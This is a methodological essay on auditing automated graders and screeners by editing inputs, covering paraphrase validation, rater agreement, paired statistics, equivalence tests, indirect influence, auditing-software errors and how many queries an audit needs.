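The easiest way to check whether an altered text keeps its meaning is a similarity score. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and software measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. A high score shows that two texts are about the same thing, but not that they say the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded instructions for AI graders had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. Human raters gave the same rewordings an average of 76 out of 100 for equivalence. The study counts this as high, and the two scales aren't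 directly comparable, but 76 leaves more room for doubt than 0.93 suggests. Similarity also stayed high across all the datasets, models and instructions in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which examined whether rewriting by language models makes writing less varied. Yet *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when instructed to edit only the grammar.

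A stricter check uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and it has to run in both directions. If a paraphrase of "call a short meeting with the whole group" drops the word "whole", it follows from the original, but the reverse isn't true. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) included this check in a series of filters for reworded questions. It discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then used a language model to check that both versions requested exactly the same information, and then required each version to follow from the other with a score of at least 0.75. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the filters in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it could have missed its own habitual errors, but stricter validation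 by several judges left the paper's conclusions unchanged.

*Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on rewritten scientific papers, also measures factual consistency in both directions, but it reports the average, which can hide a loss in one direction. Its rewrites show how changing a paper's style can also change its meaning. A confident version calls a pattern "fully consistent" with a conclusion, while a hesitant one says it "would seem consistent". A reviewer could reasonably treat those as claims of different strength.

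People should therefore check at least a sample of the altered inputs, without knowing what the auditor hopes to find. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators independently judged 328 pairs before anyone ran the systems under test. The annotators belonged to the same research group, but their instructions did not reveal which verdict would favour the study. The study concluded that the paraphrase kept the original meaning in 319 pairs (97.3%). But the sample covered 29 types of paraphrase, with about 11 pairs each, so all nine failures could have come from a single type.

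Some types of edit are much harder to get right than others. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic filters with human ratings of 4,452 paraphrases. Among paraphrases that passed the filters, human raters accepted 93% of those in a more formal style but only 43% of those that switched between active and passive voice. The models writing the paraphrases often added synonyms or deleted content while changing the voice. An overall acceptance rate would have hidden this difference, so the auditor should report the rate for each type of edit.

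Checkers can agree on most pairs by chance. If 95% of pairs are equivalent, two inattentive raters who each say "equivalent" at random 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The inattentive raters would get a kappa of about 0, compared with 0.78 for the raters in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. It also matters who is agreeing with whom. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 97–98% agreement on 1,072 pairs and states that this is between people and its software, not among the people.

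Auditors can check whether raters are paying attention by including some pairs known to be faulty. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, gave raters both pairs that an automatic filter had accepted and pairs it had rejected. The study also shuffled the order within each pair so that raters could not tell from position which sentence was the original.

### When the paraphrase is better than the original

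Even a perfect check that a rewrite keeps the original's meaning can miss an improvement in quality. *CLEAR* (2025) examined arguments rewritten by language models and found that the new versions were shorter, more coherent and more persuasive. A grader could be right to give such a rewrite a higher score even when the meaning is unchanged.

Raters should therefore score the two versions separately as well as compare their meaning. The auditor can mix originals and paraphrases, remove all labels and give each rater only one version of any answer. The raters then use the official scoring guide. If human raters also give the paraphrases higher marks, the auditor should not treat the two versions as equal in the construct being scored. Kabra and colleagues used a less neutral method with one of their two groups of raters, who saw the original essay and its score before scoring the altered one.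 Those raters knew which version was altered and could start from the original score.

### Fixing the rejection rule

Before seeing any scores, the auditor should set the criteria for rejecting a paraphrase. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to look for faults only in the pairs with surprising results.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that an auditor could adopt almost unchanged. The researchers were studying whether language models attend to a safe person or animal before an object in greater danger, and wanted to know if the wording of their 285 questions mattered. One model rewrote each question under instructions to keep every fact, number and option. Two models from other developers then independently judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task, read as natural English and really changed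 the wording. The researchers discarded any rewrite that failed any criterion with either judge, rather than repairing it. This left 262 questions, covering all 34 original scenarios. The researchers read 50 of these and found no changes of meaning, though finding none in a sample of that size is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

Requiring unanimity is stricter than the majority vote in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (2025), which keeps a pair if two of three people approve it. Suppose each of three checkers independently misses a faulty paraphrase 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a good one 10% of the time. A majority vote lets through about 10% of the faulty paraphrases and keeps 97% of the good ones. Unanimity lets through under 1% of the faulty ones but keeps only 73% of the good ones. For an audit, the stricter rule is usually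 worth the loss, since discarded paraphrases are easy to replace and a faulty one may be mistaken for a fault in the grader. If the checkers tend to miss the same faults, more faulty paraphrases will get through than these figures suggest.

Auditors can't use the scores themselves to check that altered inputs keep their original meaning. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, generated about 265,000 paraphrases of exam questions and validated them using the answers of the models they were testing. They found, for example, that average accuracy was the same on the first and last paraphrase of each question. But both sets of paraphrases could be equally flawed, and a model would also change its answer if a paraphrase changed the question's meaning. The researchers say they still need manual checks.

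### Changing one thing at a time

If an edit changes two properties at once, auditors can't attribute a change in the score to either one. Precise instructions to the paraphrasing model can help isolate a single property. Chataigner and colleagues define each type of paraphrase by a narrow rule, such as changing only the prepositions, and check whether the model's output follows it.

When editing can't easily separate two properties, a better comparison may help. Walsh and Ivan's rewrites at grade levels 7.6 and 13.2 averaged 48.2 and 48.9 words. Comparing those two versions with each other, instead of with the 54-word originals, removes nearly all the difference in length. Because a language model wrote both, the comparison also reduces the risk that one is simply more polished. For stock phrases, the auditor can copy another of Li and colleagues' designs, in which they inserted either a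 sentence of interest or a neutral one of exactly the same length. If the stock phrase and a neutral sentence of equal length both raise the score by 0.3, the phrase has no special effect.

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) shows what can happen without such a comparison. It damaged one aspect of scientific papers at a time, on the assumption that AI reviewers' scores for the other aspects should stay the same. When the edits made the research less sound, soundness scores did not change significantly, but presentation scores fell. The study concludes that the reviewers marked down the wrong aspect. They may have, but the edits could also have made the papers harder to follow.

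### Choosing the base inputs

The base inputs are the original texts that the auditor edits. They should cover the score range from near the bottom to near the top, because padding might raise the scores of weak answers but not strong ones. Walsh and Ivan divided their 1-to-5 scale into ten equal bands and drew up to two answers from each band for each of 30 questions. That would have given 600 answers, but some bands were empty for some questions, so they ended up with 545.

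If the grader is noisy and the auditor chooses answers by their scores, some answers in the top band will be there by luck and will tend to score lower next time, edited or not. The auditor should therefore score the originals again alongside the edited versions and compare the new scores.

A sample spread evenly over the scale also has a different mix of scores from real submissions. For example, padding might add 0.5 points to answers scored below 2 and nothing to the rest. If those answers make up a quarter of the sample but only 4% of real submissions, the average effect is 0.125 points in the sample and 0.02 points in real submissions. Both averages are useful, but the auditor should state which group each one describes.

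Real submissions make the best base inputs, though an outsider may have to use a public collection of essays or ask volunteers to write some. A language model may have been trained on the public essays, perhaps with their human scores. Base inputs can also come from templates. Ribeiro and colleagues filled gaps in templates to generate thousands of short test sentences, such as "I didn't love the food". Such sentences suit a test of sentiment scoring, but few essays consist of them, and a fault that appears only in artificial text may not affect anyone. The auditor should settle the list of base inputs before seeing how the edits affect scores. Li and colleagues had five reviewers assess each scenario without seeing any model's answers, kept those on which at least four agreed, and then froze the set.

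### A worked example

Suppose the auditor wants to test a teamwork grader with the question about Kendra and Alex's group project. The base input is a 32-word answer.

| Version | Text | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | They should draft a schedule together and show it to the group before fixing any dates. That way people can say which tasks they want and point out deadlines they can't meet. | Unknown |
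| Paraphrase | Before fixing any dates, they should write a draft schedule together and let the group see it. Members can then ask for the tasks they prefer and flag deadlines they can't make. | Same as the original |
| Padded | The original, followed by: Kendra and Alex are leading a group project together, and they disagree about how to plan it. | No higher than the original |
| Reversed | They should draft a schedule together and show it to the group after fixing every date. That way nobody can ask for other tasks or complain about the deadlines they can't meet. | Lower than the original |

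The paraphrase also has 32 words, so length can't explain a difference in score. An earlier draft might have said that members "can then choose their tasks". A checker should reject that wording, because choosing a task gives the group more say than asking for one, and a test of collaboration might score the paraphrase higher for that.

The padding repeats information already in the question. A sentence such as "This would help everyone to trust the plan" would have been a mistake because it gives a reason for the advice.

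The reversed version keeps the topic, tone and length but excludes the group from the decision. The auditor also has to rewrite the reason given in the second sentence. If only "before fixing any dates" were changed to "after fixing every date", the second sentence would no longer make sense, and the grader might lower the score for incoherence.

If the grader gave these four versions 4.0, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.0, it would have passed the paraphrase test and failed the other two. It would appear to reward the extra sentence and ignore whether the group had any say. One answer isn't enough to establish either pattern, so the auditor would make the same three edits to several hundred other answers.

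## Inferring surface-feature reliance from score differences

If a teamwork grader gives an answer 4.0 and a paraphrase of it 3.6, the auditor would like to conclude that the grader reacts to wording. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The two inputs are equal in the construct.
2. A valid score depends only on the construct.
3. The difference is larger than the scorer's own variation.

If all three hold, the score depends on something besides the construct. In the earlier model, where *S* = *aC* + *bF* + *E*, subtracting the original's score from the edited version's gives

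*d* = *a*Δ*C* + *b*Δ*F* + Δ*E*

where Δ means the change from the original to the edited version. The first premise makes Δ*C* zero, and the third says that Δ*E* is too small to explain *d*. That leaves *b*Δ*F*, the effect of the surface feature. The second premise makes that effect a fault.

### Unequal inputs and disputed constructs

When the first premise fails, the result can look like a real effect, because rewriting software tends to make the same unintended change every time. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score the responses of other AI models. In one experiment, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling in one of the misspelled reviews, and its score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. An auditor who missed the corrections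 could conclude that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

To correct for unintended changes, Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the review still scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so the difference between their scores was zero, as it should have been. The average of such differences over many texts estimates the average treatment effect, the average change in score from changing one attribute and nothing else. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute.

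An auditor who varies reading level can't assume that the simpler and more complex versions of an answer have the same content, because simplifying may drop details and making the answer more complex may add some. But the method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The second premise fails if the score is supposed to respond to the feature, as a language test's score should respond to spelling. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that the size of an edit doesn't show whether it matters, since changing two words can alter a claim and rewriting a paragraph may leave it unchanged.

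A vendor might also reply that its score is a prediction, not a measurement. Suppose applicants who submit PDFs stay longer in their jobs. A tool that predicts how long people stay could then be more accurate by giving PDFs extra points, and an auditor who converted a résumé to PDF would see its score rise. The tool would be relying on file format, but whether that is a fault depends on what the vendor promised. A vendor that sells its score as a measure of personality or skill can't use this defence.

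### The scorer's own variation

The auditor tests the third premise by submitting identical inputs repeatedly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models each score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, three times. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1000, the variance between repeats was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 61 points. A 60-point change after one edit to one essay would therefore be within the range expected from repeat scoring alone.

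Much of this variation came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance, depending on the model. An outsider usually can't change it, but can average several scores of each version. With three scores of each, the 61 points fall to about 35. Averaging reduces this noise but doesn't correct a model's bias. Sunkavalli found that one or two scores per essay were enough for a model to score consistently, yet on three of four sets of English essays even the best model was less accurate than a second human rater.

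A simple way to organise the comparison is to submit every original twice, treat the second submission as an edit that changes nothing, and calculate the same statistics for the repeats as for the real edits. Subtracting one result from the other can be misleading, however. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent each item to language-model graders four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a reworded set. They subtracted each grader's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement on reworded ones. A grader that often disagrees with itself on identical prompts has little agreement left to lose, so it can appear unaffected by the rewording. They therefore don't interpret results for any grader that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

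Differences in numerical scores have a similar problem. When two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so subtracting one average change from the other understates the effect of paraphrasing. Suppose the average absolute change is 0.40 points for repeats and 0.45 for paraphrases. If the differences are roughly normal and centred on zero, paraphrasing itself contributes √(0.45² − 0.40²), or about 0.21 points, roughly four times the 0.05 given by subtraction.

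### Three summaries of the same pairs

For each pair, the auditor calculates *d* = score(edited) − score(original). The mean shift is the mean of *d*, and the mean absolute difference is the mean of |*d*|. The rank correlation compares the order of the original scores with that of the edited scores, and equals 1 if the two orders are the same. The table shows invented scores for six résumés after two different edits.

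| Résumé | Original | With padding | As a PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| B | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| D | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| E | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| F | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| **Mean shift** | | +0.9 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute difference** | | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Converting the résumés to PDF changed every applicant's score by 0.9 points, but the mean shift was zero because three scores rose and three fell. An auditor who reported only the mean shift would call this tool stable. Rhea and colleagues found this pattern in Crystal, where changing the file format caused no significant overall shift but reordered the applicants.

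Rank correlation, by contrast, ignores a shift that changes every score equally. In Sunkavalli's study, all 12 models' scores had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the highest model average was 219 points above the lowest. Rank correlation also depends on how widely the original scores are spread. The same changes of 0.9 points would hardly affect the order of résumés with scores from 0 to 100. Auditors should therefore compare the correlation after an edit with the correlation between repeated scorings of the same inputs.

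Which statistic matters depends on whether scores are compared with a fixed pass mark or with each other. If every applicant padded their résumé, the order would stay the same, but more of them would reach a fixed pass mark. If only some did, they would overtake the others. The PDF conversion would change the order even if everyone used it. For scales with only a few grades, the auditor can add the flip rate, which is the share of inputs whose grade changes. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports it alongside the mean absolute difference.

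### Paired effect sizes

The auditor needs to know whether a mean shift could be due to chance. Suppose 100 essays gain an average of 0.2 points from an edit. Scores vary between essays with a standard deviation of 1.0, but the 100 differences have a standard deviation of only 0.5, because a good essay tends to score well in both versions. The paired effect size, *d_z*, is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

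*d_z* = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

Dividing the mean score difference by the standard deviation of the differences, then multiplying by the square root of the number of pairs, gives the test statistic, here 0.4 × 10 = 4, well above the usual threshold of about 2. An auditor who treated the two versions as unrelated groups of essays would get 0.2 / (1.0 × √(2/100)), or about 1.4, and miss the effect.

A large *d_z* means that an effect is consistent, but the effect may still be too small to matter. A grader that added 0.01 points to nearly every padded essay would have an enormous *d_z*, so the auditor should also report the shift in points. If the scores move in jumps, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a useful alternative to a test of the mean. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses, so a few huge changes can't dominate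 the result.

The pairs also have to be independent. Three paraphrases of one essay provide less evidence than paraphrases of three essays. The auditor can average the differences for each essay first, or use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. Each draw should select an essay with all its versions.

### Testing many edits

An audit that tests 20 edits at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average if none of the edits had an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Bonferroni's correction, one of two that Rhea and colleagues describe, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 edits would need a *p*-value below 0.0025. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the edit had no effect. The correction keeps the chance of any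 false alarm below 5%, but it can miss real effects.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. Suppose five edits have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only the first edit counts as a finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds for the first three are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so all three count. Bonferroni's correction is the safer choice for a report that accuses a vendor of a specific fault, while the Benjamini-Hochberg correction suits an initial search for edits to examine further.

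Sunkavalli used a third method when comparing versions of the same model. If a new version scored no differently, each essay's change would be as likely to be positive as negative. Sunkavalli therefore flipped the signs at random many times, each time recording the largest average shift among all the comparisons. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of these random maximums. A similar check prevented a false finding elsewhere in the study. Adjusting for how harshly the models scored appeared to reverse the ranking of 16 of the 66 pairs of models, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the study's measure of agreement, and only a reversal above 0.107 would have stood out from chance.

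### When an auditor can call a score stable

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that an edit had no effect, because the audit may have used too few pairs to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting scores, the auditor chooses a margin, such as ±0.10 points, within which a shift would be too small to matter. The auditor then tests whether the data rule out a shift of −0.10 or lower, and separately whether they rule out +0.10 or higher. With both tests at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Lakens describes four possible outcomes when an ordinary significance test accompanies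 the equivalence test. The intervals here are invented:

| 90% interval for the mean shift | Different from zero? | Within ±0.10? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 to 0.05 | No | Yes | Stable on average |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes | A real shift, but too small to matter |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Yes | No | A real shift, possibly large enough to matter |
| −0.15 to 0.20 | No | No | Undetermined |

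The auditor should always test for both a difference and equivalence. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* tests for equivalence only after finding no significant difference, so its procedure can't identify score differences that are statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent.

The choice of margin is hard to justify. On a scale with half-point grades, a shift of 0.10 would change about one grade in five, so even ±0.10 may be too generous. When there is no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. That is a poor rule for audits, because an auditor could widen the margin by sending fewer queries. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which examines whether a language model can replace a human annotator, sets the margin at a fraction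 of the variation among human annotators. If two human graders typically differ by 0.4 points, half of that would give a margin of 0.2. But much of the disagreement between humans is random and averages out. A scorer that rewards rare words favors the same kind of writer every time, so the margin for a systematic effect like this should be narrower.

An equivalence test can also support the first premise. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three people rated each of 250 edited pairs on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the versions were equal. The average ratings for qualities such as factual consistency and completeness were all within 0.06 of 3, and every equivalence test passed with a margin of 0.30. So the versions were nearly equal on average, although individual pairs could still have differed.

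Tests of a grader's mean shift have the same weakness. With enough résumés, the PDF conversion in the earlier table would pass an equivalence test because its score gains and losses cancel. Before calling a score stable, the auditor should also set a margin for how much the mean absolute difference may exceed the one found by scoring identical inputs repeatedly.

### Comparing sensitivity to wording and content

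Because a scorer that gives every answer a 3 would pass any paraphrase test, Chen and colleagues measure two proportions. Invariance, *S*, is the share of construct-preserving edits after which a verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, *R*, is the share of construct-changing edits after which it changes. A constant scorer has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of the two is possible, so neither can be inferred from the other. Averaging them doesn't help, since both of these useless scorers would get 0.5.

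In one study, seven language models judged whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. The models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Sensitivity was 12 percentage points higher for edits that made a claim cover more situations than for edits that made it sound more certain. An audit should therefore change the content in several ways.

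Suppose a teamwork grader's scores have a mean absolute change of 0.10 points when the same input is repeated, 0.45 when it is paraphrased and 0.50 when content is removed. (These numbers are invented.) Paraphrasing changes the scores far more than noise does, and almost as much as removing content does, so this grader is oversensitive and appears to rely on wording. A second grader, with changes of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, would look much better in a test that used only paraphrases, but it is overstable because its scores barely change when content is removed. A good grader might have changes of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.90.

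The comparison requires checking the direction of the score changes and the size of the edits. Removing content should lower scores, so if half of the 0.50-point changes were increases, the scores would be changing in response to the edit without reflecting the lost content. A grader will probably react more to the loss of half an answer than to the loss of one sentence, so the auditor could make paraphrasing look harmless by deleting more. Human graders can provide a benchmark. If they deduct 1.5 points for the missing content and nothing for the paraphrase, the automated grader's changes of 0.50 for the deletion and 0.45 for the paraphrase are both faults.

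The same grader can respond too little to some changes in an essay and too much to others. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three essay-scoring models. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed scores by only 2% to 10%, and almost half of the scores that changed went up. Yet adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised one model's scores on one question by an average of half the scale. Two expert raters agreed that the shuffled essays should have lost marks, and recommended a small deduction for added words of this kind. Both faults could arise because the models seemed to base their scores on a few individual words, and very little on word order or the essay's meaning.

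### What a divergence does not reveal

Even a well-supported divergence doesn't identify the responsible feature if the edit changed several at once. Single-feature edits help, but features may interact. For example, rare words might raise scores only in long essays, so an auditor who tested them only in short essays would miss the effect.

A score difference also doesn't show how common the effect is among real inputs. Few students would write "loyalty gratitude friendship" in an essay unless someone had told them it would raise their score. If real submissions are available, the auditor can count how often the feature occurs in them and check which submissions it affects most.

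The auditor should rescore the originals for this check, as when choosing base inputs by their scores, because chance can otherwise make an edit appear to help weak essays. Sunkavalli faced the same problem when comparing the models with human raters. On the ENEM essays, the models appeared to give the weakest fifth 62 points too many and the strongest fifth 216 too few. Sunkavalli then checked the pattern on four sets of English essays with two human ratings per essay, using one rating to sort the essays and the other to measure the gap. The pattern held in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

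Finally, a score can change without changing a decision. If an edit lowers scores by 0.2 points and the pass mark is 3.0, the decision changes only for people who would otherwise have scored between 3.0 and 3.2. Where many people are near the pass mark, a shift can be very damaging. One of the models in Sunkavalli's study, Amazon's Nova Lite, scored the ENEM essays an average of 148 points below the human reference. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed by the human scores but failed by the model's.

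### Features that act through other features

An edit can also fail to reveal a feature's influence. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders excluded race from their decisions but used zip codes. In a segregated city, a zip code reveals a lot about race. An auditor who changed only the applicant's race on the form would see no change in the decision and might conclude that race had no influence, even though it influenced the decision indirectly through the zip code.

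A résumé-screening tool might give the same score when an auditor changes the name from David to Maria, but still deduct points for a career break or a degree from a women's college. The unchanged score shows only that the tool doesn't react to the name.

Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence by changing the other features until nobody could use them to predict the feature in question. Suppose the feature is membership of one of two groups, and the 80th percentile of income is $50,000 in one group and $70,000 in the other. The method moves people at the 80th percentile of either group to $60,000, and does the same at every other percentile. Each person keeps their place within their group, but income no longer reveals which group they belong to. After treating every other feature in this way, the auditor runs the unchanged model on the new data. The indirect influence of the feature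 is the resulting loss of accuracy:

influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

The method treats one feature at a time, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remove all the influence. For example, income and occupation might each reveal nothing alone but identify the group in combination. The method also requires a table of features and the true outcomes, such as who repaid a loan. An outsider without the outcomes could still measure how much the scores change. The method is much harder to apply to essays because a text has no fixed list of features to adjust.

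Indirect influence is not necessarily a fault. A zip code may contain useful information that has nothing to do with race, and the method doesn't show whether a lender is justified in using it. But if an auditor changes only a name or a declared group and the score stays the same, the auditor should report that the edit had no effect, and shouldn't conclude that the characteristic has no influence.

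### Errors in the auditor's own software

The scores that an auditor analyses have usually passed through software that makes the edits, submits the inputs and extracts the results. A mistake in this software can create an effect or hide one. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks, using two small open-weight models and 200 items from each benchmark. They applied edits to the format, the wording and the attribute being tested, and found five kinds of failure:

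- **Edits that never arrived.** One edit was meant to change the style of the answer labels, but the scoring program didn't read the field that contained them. On two benchmarks, the model received exactly the same text as before in every case.
- **Failed extraction.** A program that searched the model's responses for answers could read only 44% of them on one benchmark, and it marked the rest wrong. When an edit changed how the model phrased its responses, the score changed because the program could read more or fewer of them.
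- **Unfaithful scoring.** A score of 0.99 on a test of stereotyping looked like excellent fairness, but the program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. In another case, the program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so it fell back on a default answer, and the measured effect of changes in format and wording was exactly zero.
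- **Broken pairing.** The program resampled the original and edited scores separately, which made the uncertainty estimates unreliable.
- **Misread metrics.** One model's score did not change at all when the researchers swapped demographic groups in a test of social bias. This could mean that the model was fair or that the benchmark didn't work, and the number alone couldn't settle which.

Li and colleagues introduced the error with the 50 most likely words while repairing an earlier one. After all the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. They then applied six checks, including whether the edits reached the scorer and whether the uncertainty estimates kept the pairs together. They classed three combinations as ineligible, three as relying on unvalidated scoring, two as failing a numerical check and two as exploratory. None could have counted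 as confirmed, because they had not yet fully implemented all six checks. This is a case study of one audit, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

It also shows that a ratio can mislead when its denominator is small. Its main statistic divided the effect of changing the attribute by the larger of the effects of format and wording. One combination had a ratio of 84.86, mostly because the denominator was only 0.012. An auditor who compares sensitivity to content with sensitivity to wording should therefore report both values as well as their ratio.

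An audit of an essay grader can go wrong in similar ways. An upload form might strip out the blank lines the auditor added, so the edited essay arrives identical to the original and the grader appears stable. A script that looks for "4/5" might miss "4 out of 5" and record a zero, which would look like a large drop in the score. The auditor can catch many of these errors by saving the exact text submitted, reading some raw responses and recording missing scores as missing, never as zero. The auditor can also include an edit with an obvious effect, such as replacing the essay with a single word. If even that appears to leave the score unchanged, the auditor should check the software before drawing conclusions about the grader.

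## How many queries an audit needs

Auditors seldom get as many queries as they want. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) list query costs, rate limits and data-protection law among the reasons thorough audits are often infeasible. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), even a cooperative platform would agree with the auditor beforehand on a limited number of queries. The number an audit needs depends on its question. A single pair of inputs can show that a feature sometimes changes the output, but it takes hundreds of pairs to show that it rarely does.

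### Testing pairs at random

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) measures sensitivity to a feature as the share of input pairs, identical except for that feature, that receive different outputs. If saving a résumé as a PDF instead of plain text changes a résumé screener's accept-or-reject decision for one résumé in 100, the screener's sensitivity to file format is 0.01.

The simplest way to look for sensitivity is to test random pairs until one of them receives two different outputs. Call the share of such pairs ε, and assume that the system always gives identical inputs the same output. One random pair shows no change with probability 1 − ε, so *n* independent pairs all show no change with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the risk of missing the effect at or below δ, the auditor needs

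(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means *n* ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For small ε the denominator is close to ε, so *n* is about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ). If the feature matters in 1% of pairs and the auditor wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, the exact formula gives 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 pairs.

| Share of pairs in which the feature matters | Pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a change | Pairs for a 99% chance |
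|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra pairs, but detecting an effect that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Each pair takes two queries, so 299 pairs take 598. An auditor who tests 20 edits on the same 299 résumés can reuse the scores of the originals, which reduces the total from 11,960 queries to 6,279.

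### What a run without changes rules out

If the result is unchanged in all 299 pairs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the feature affects the result in no more than 1% of pairs. After *n* unchanged pairs, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. For a screener that handles 200,000 applicants, a limit of 1% allows up to 2,000 changed decisions. If a cap of 50 queries leaves the auditor with only 25 pairs, the limit is 11%.

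The limit applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. Suppose file format matters only for people with a career break, who make up 5% of applicants. A random sample of 299 résumés would include about 15 of them, and 15 unchanged pairs rule out only a rate above 18% in that group. An auditor who suspects such an effect should test 299 résumés with career breaks.

The auditor doesn't have to fix the number of pairs in advance. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor draws fresh paraphrases one at a time and stops at the first failure. After *t* paraphrases without a failure, the lower limit on the pass rate is η^(1/*t*), where η is the accepted risk of error. With η = 0.05, the limit is 90.5% after 30 paraphrases, 97.0% after 100 and 99.0% after 299.

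With this test, an auditor can safely check results repeatedly and stop when they look good, although doing so usually invalidates a statistical test. If the true pass rate is π, the chance of completing *t* queries without a failure is π^*t*, and the limit is too high only when π^*t* is below η. The chance of reporting too high a limit is therefore below η. The test runs separately for each program that generates paraphrases and reports the lowest limit, so good results on one program's paraphrases can't hide weaker evidence on another's.

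All these figures assume that the system always gives identical inputs the same decision. If 2% of identical repeats receive different decisions, 299 pairs will contain about six changes even when the feature has no effect. The auditor would need about 3,800 edited pairs and 3,800 repeats to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3% rate of changed decisions from a 2% rate.

The number of pairs needed to detect a mean shift follows a different rule. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about

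*n* = (2.8 × SD of the differences / mean shift)²

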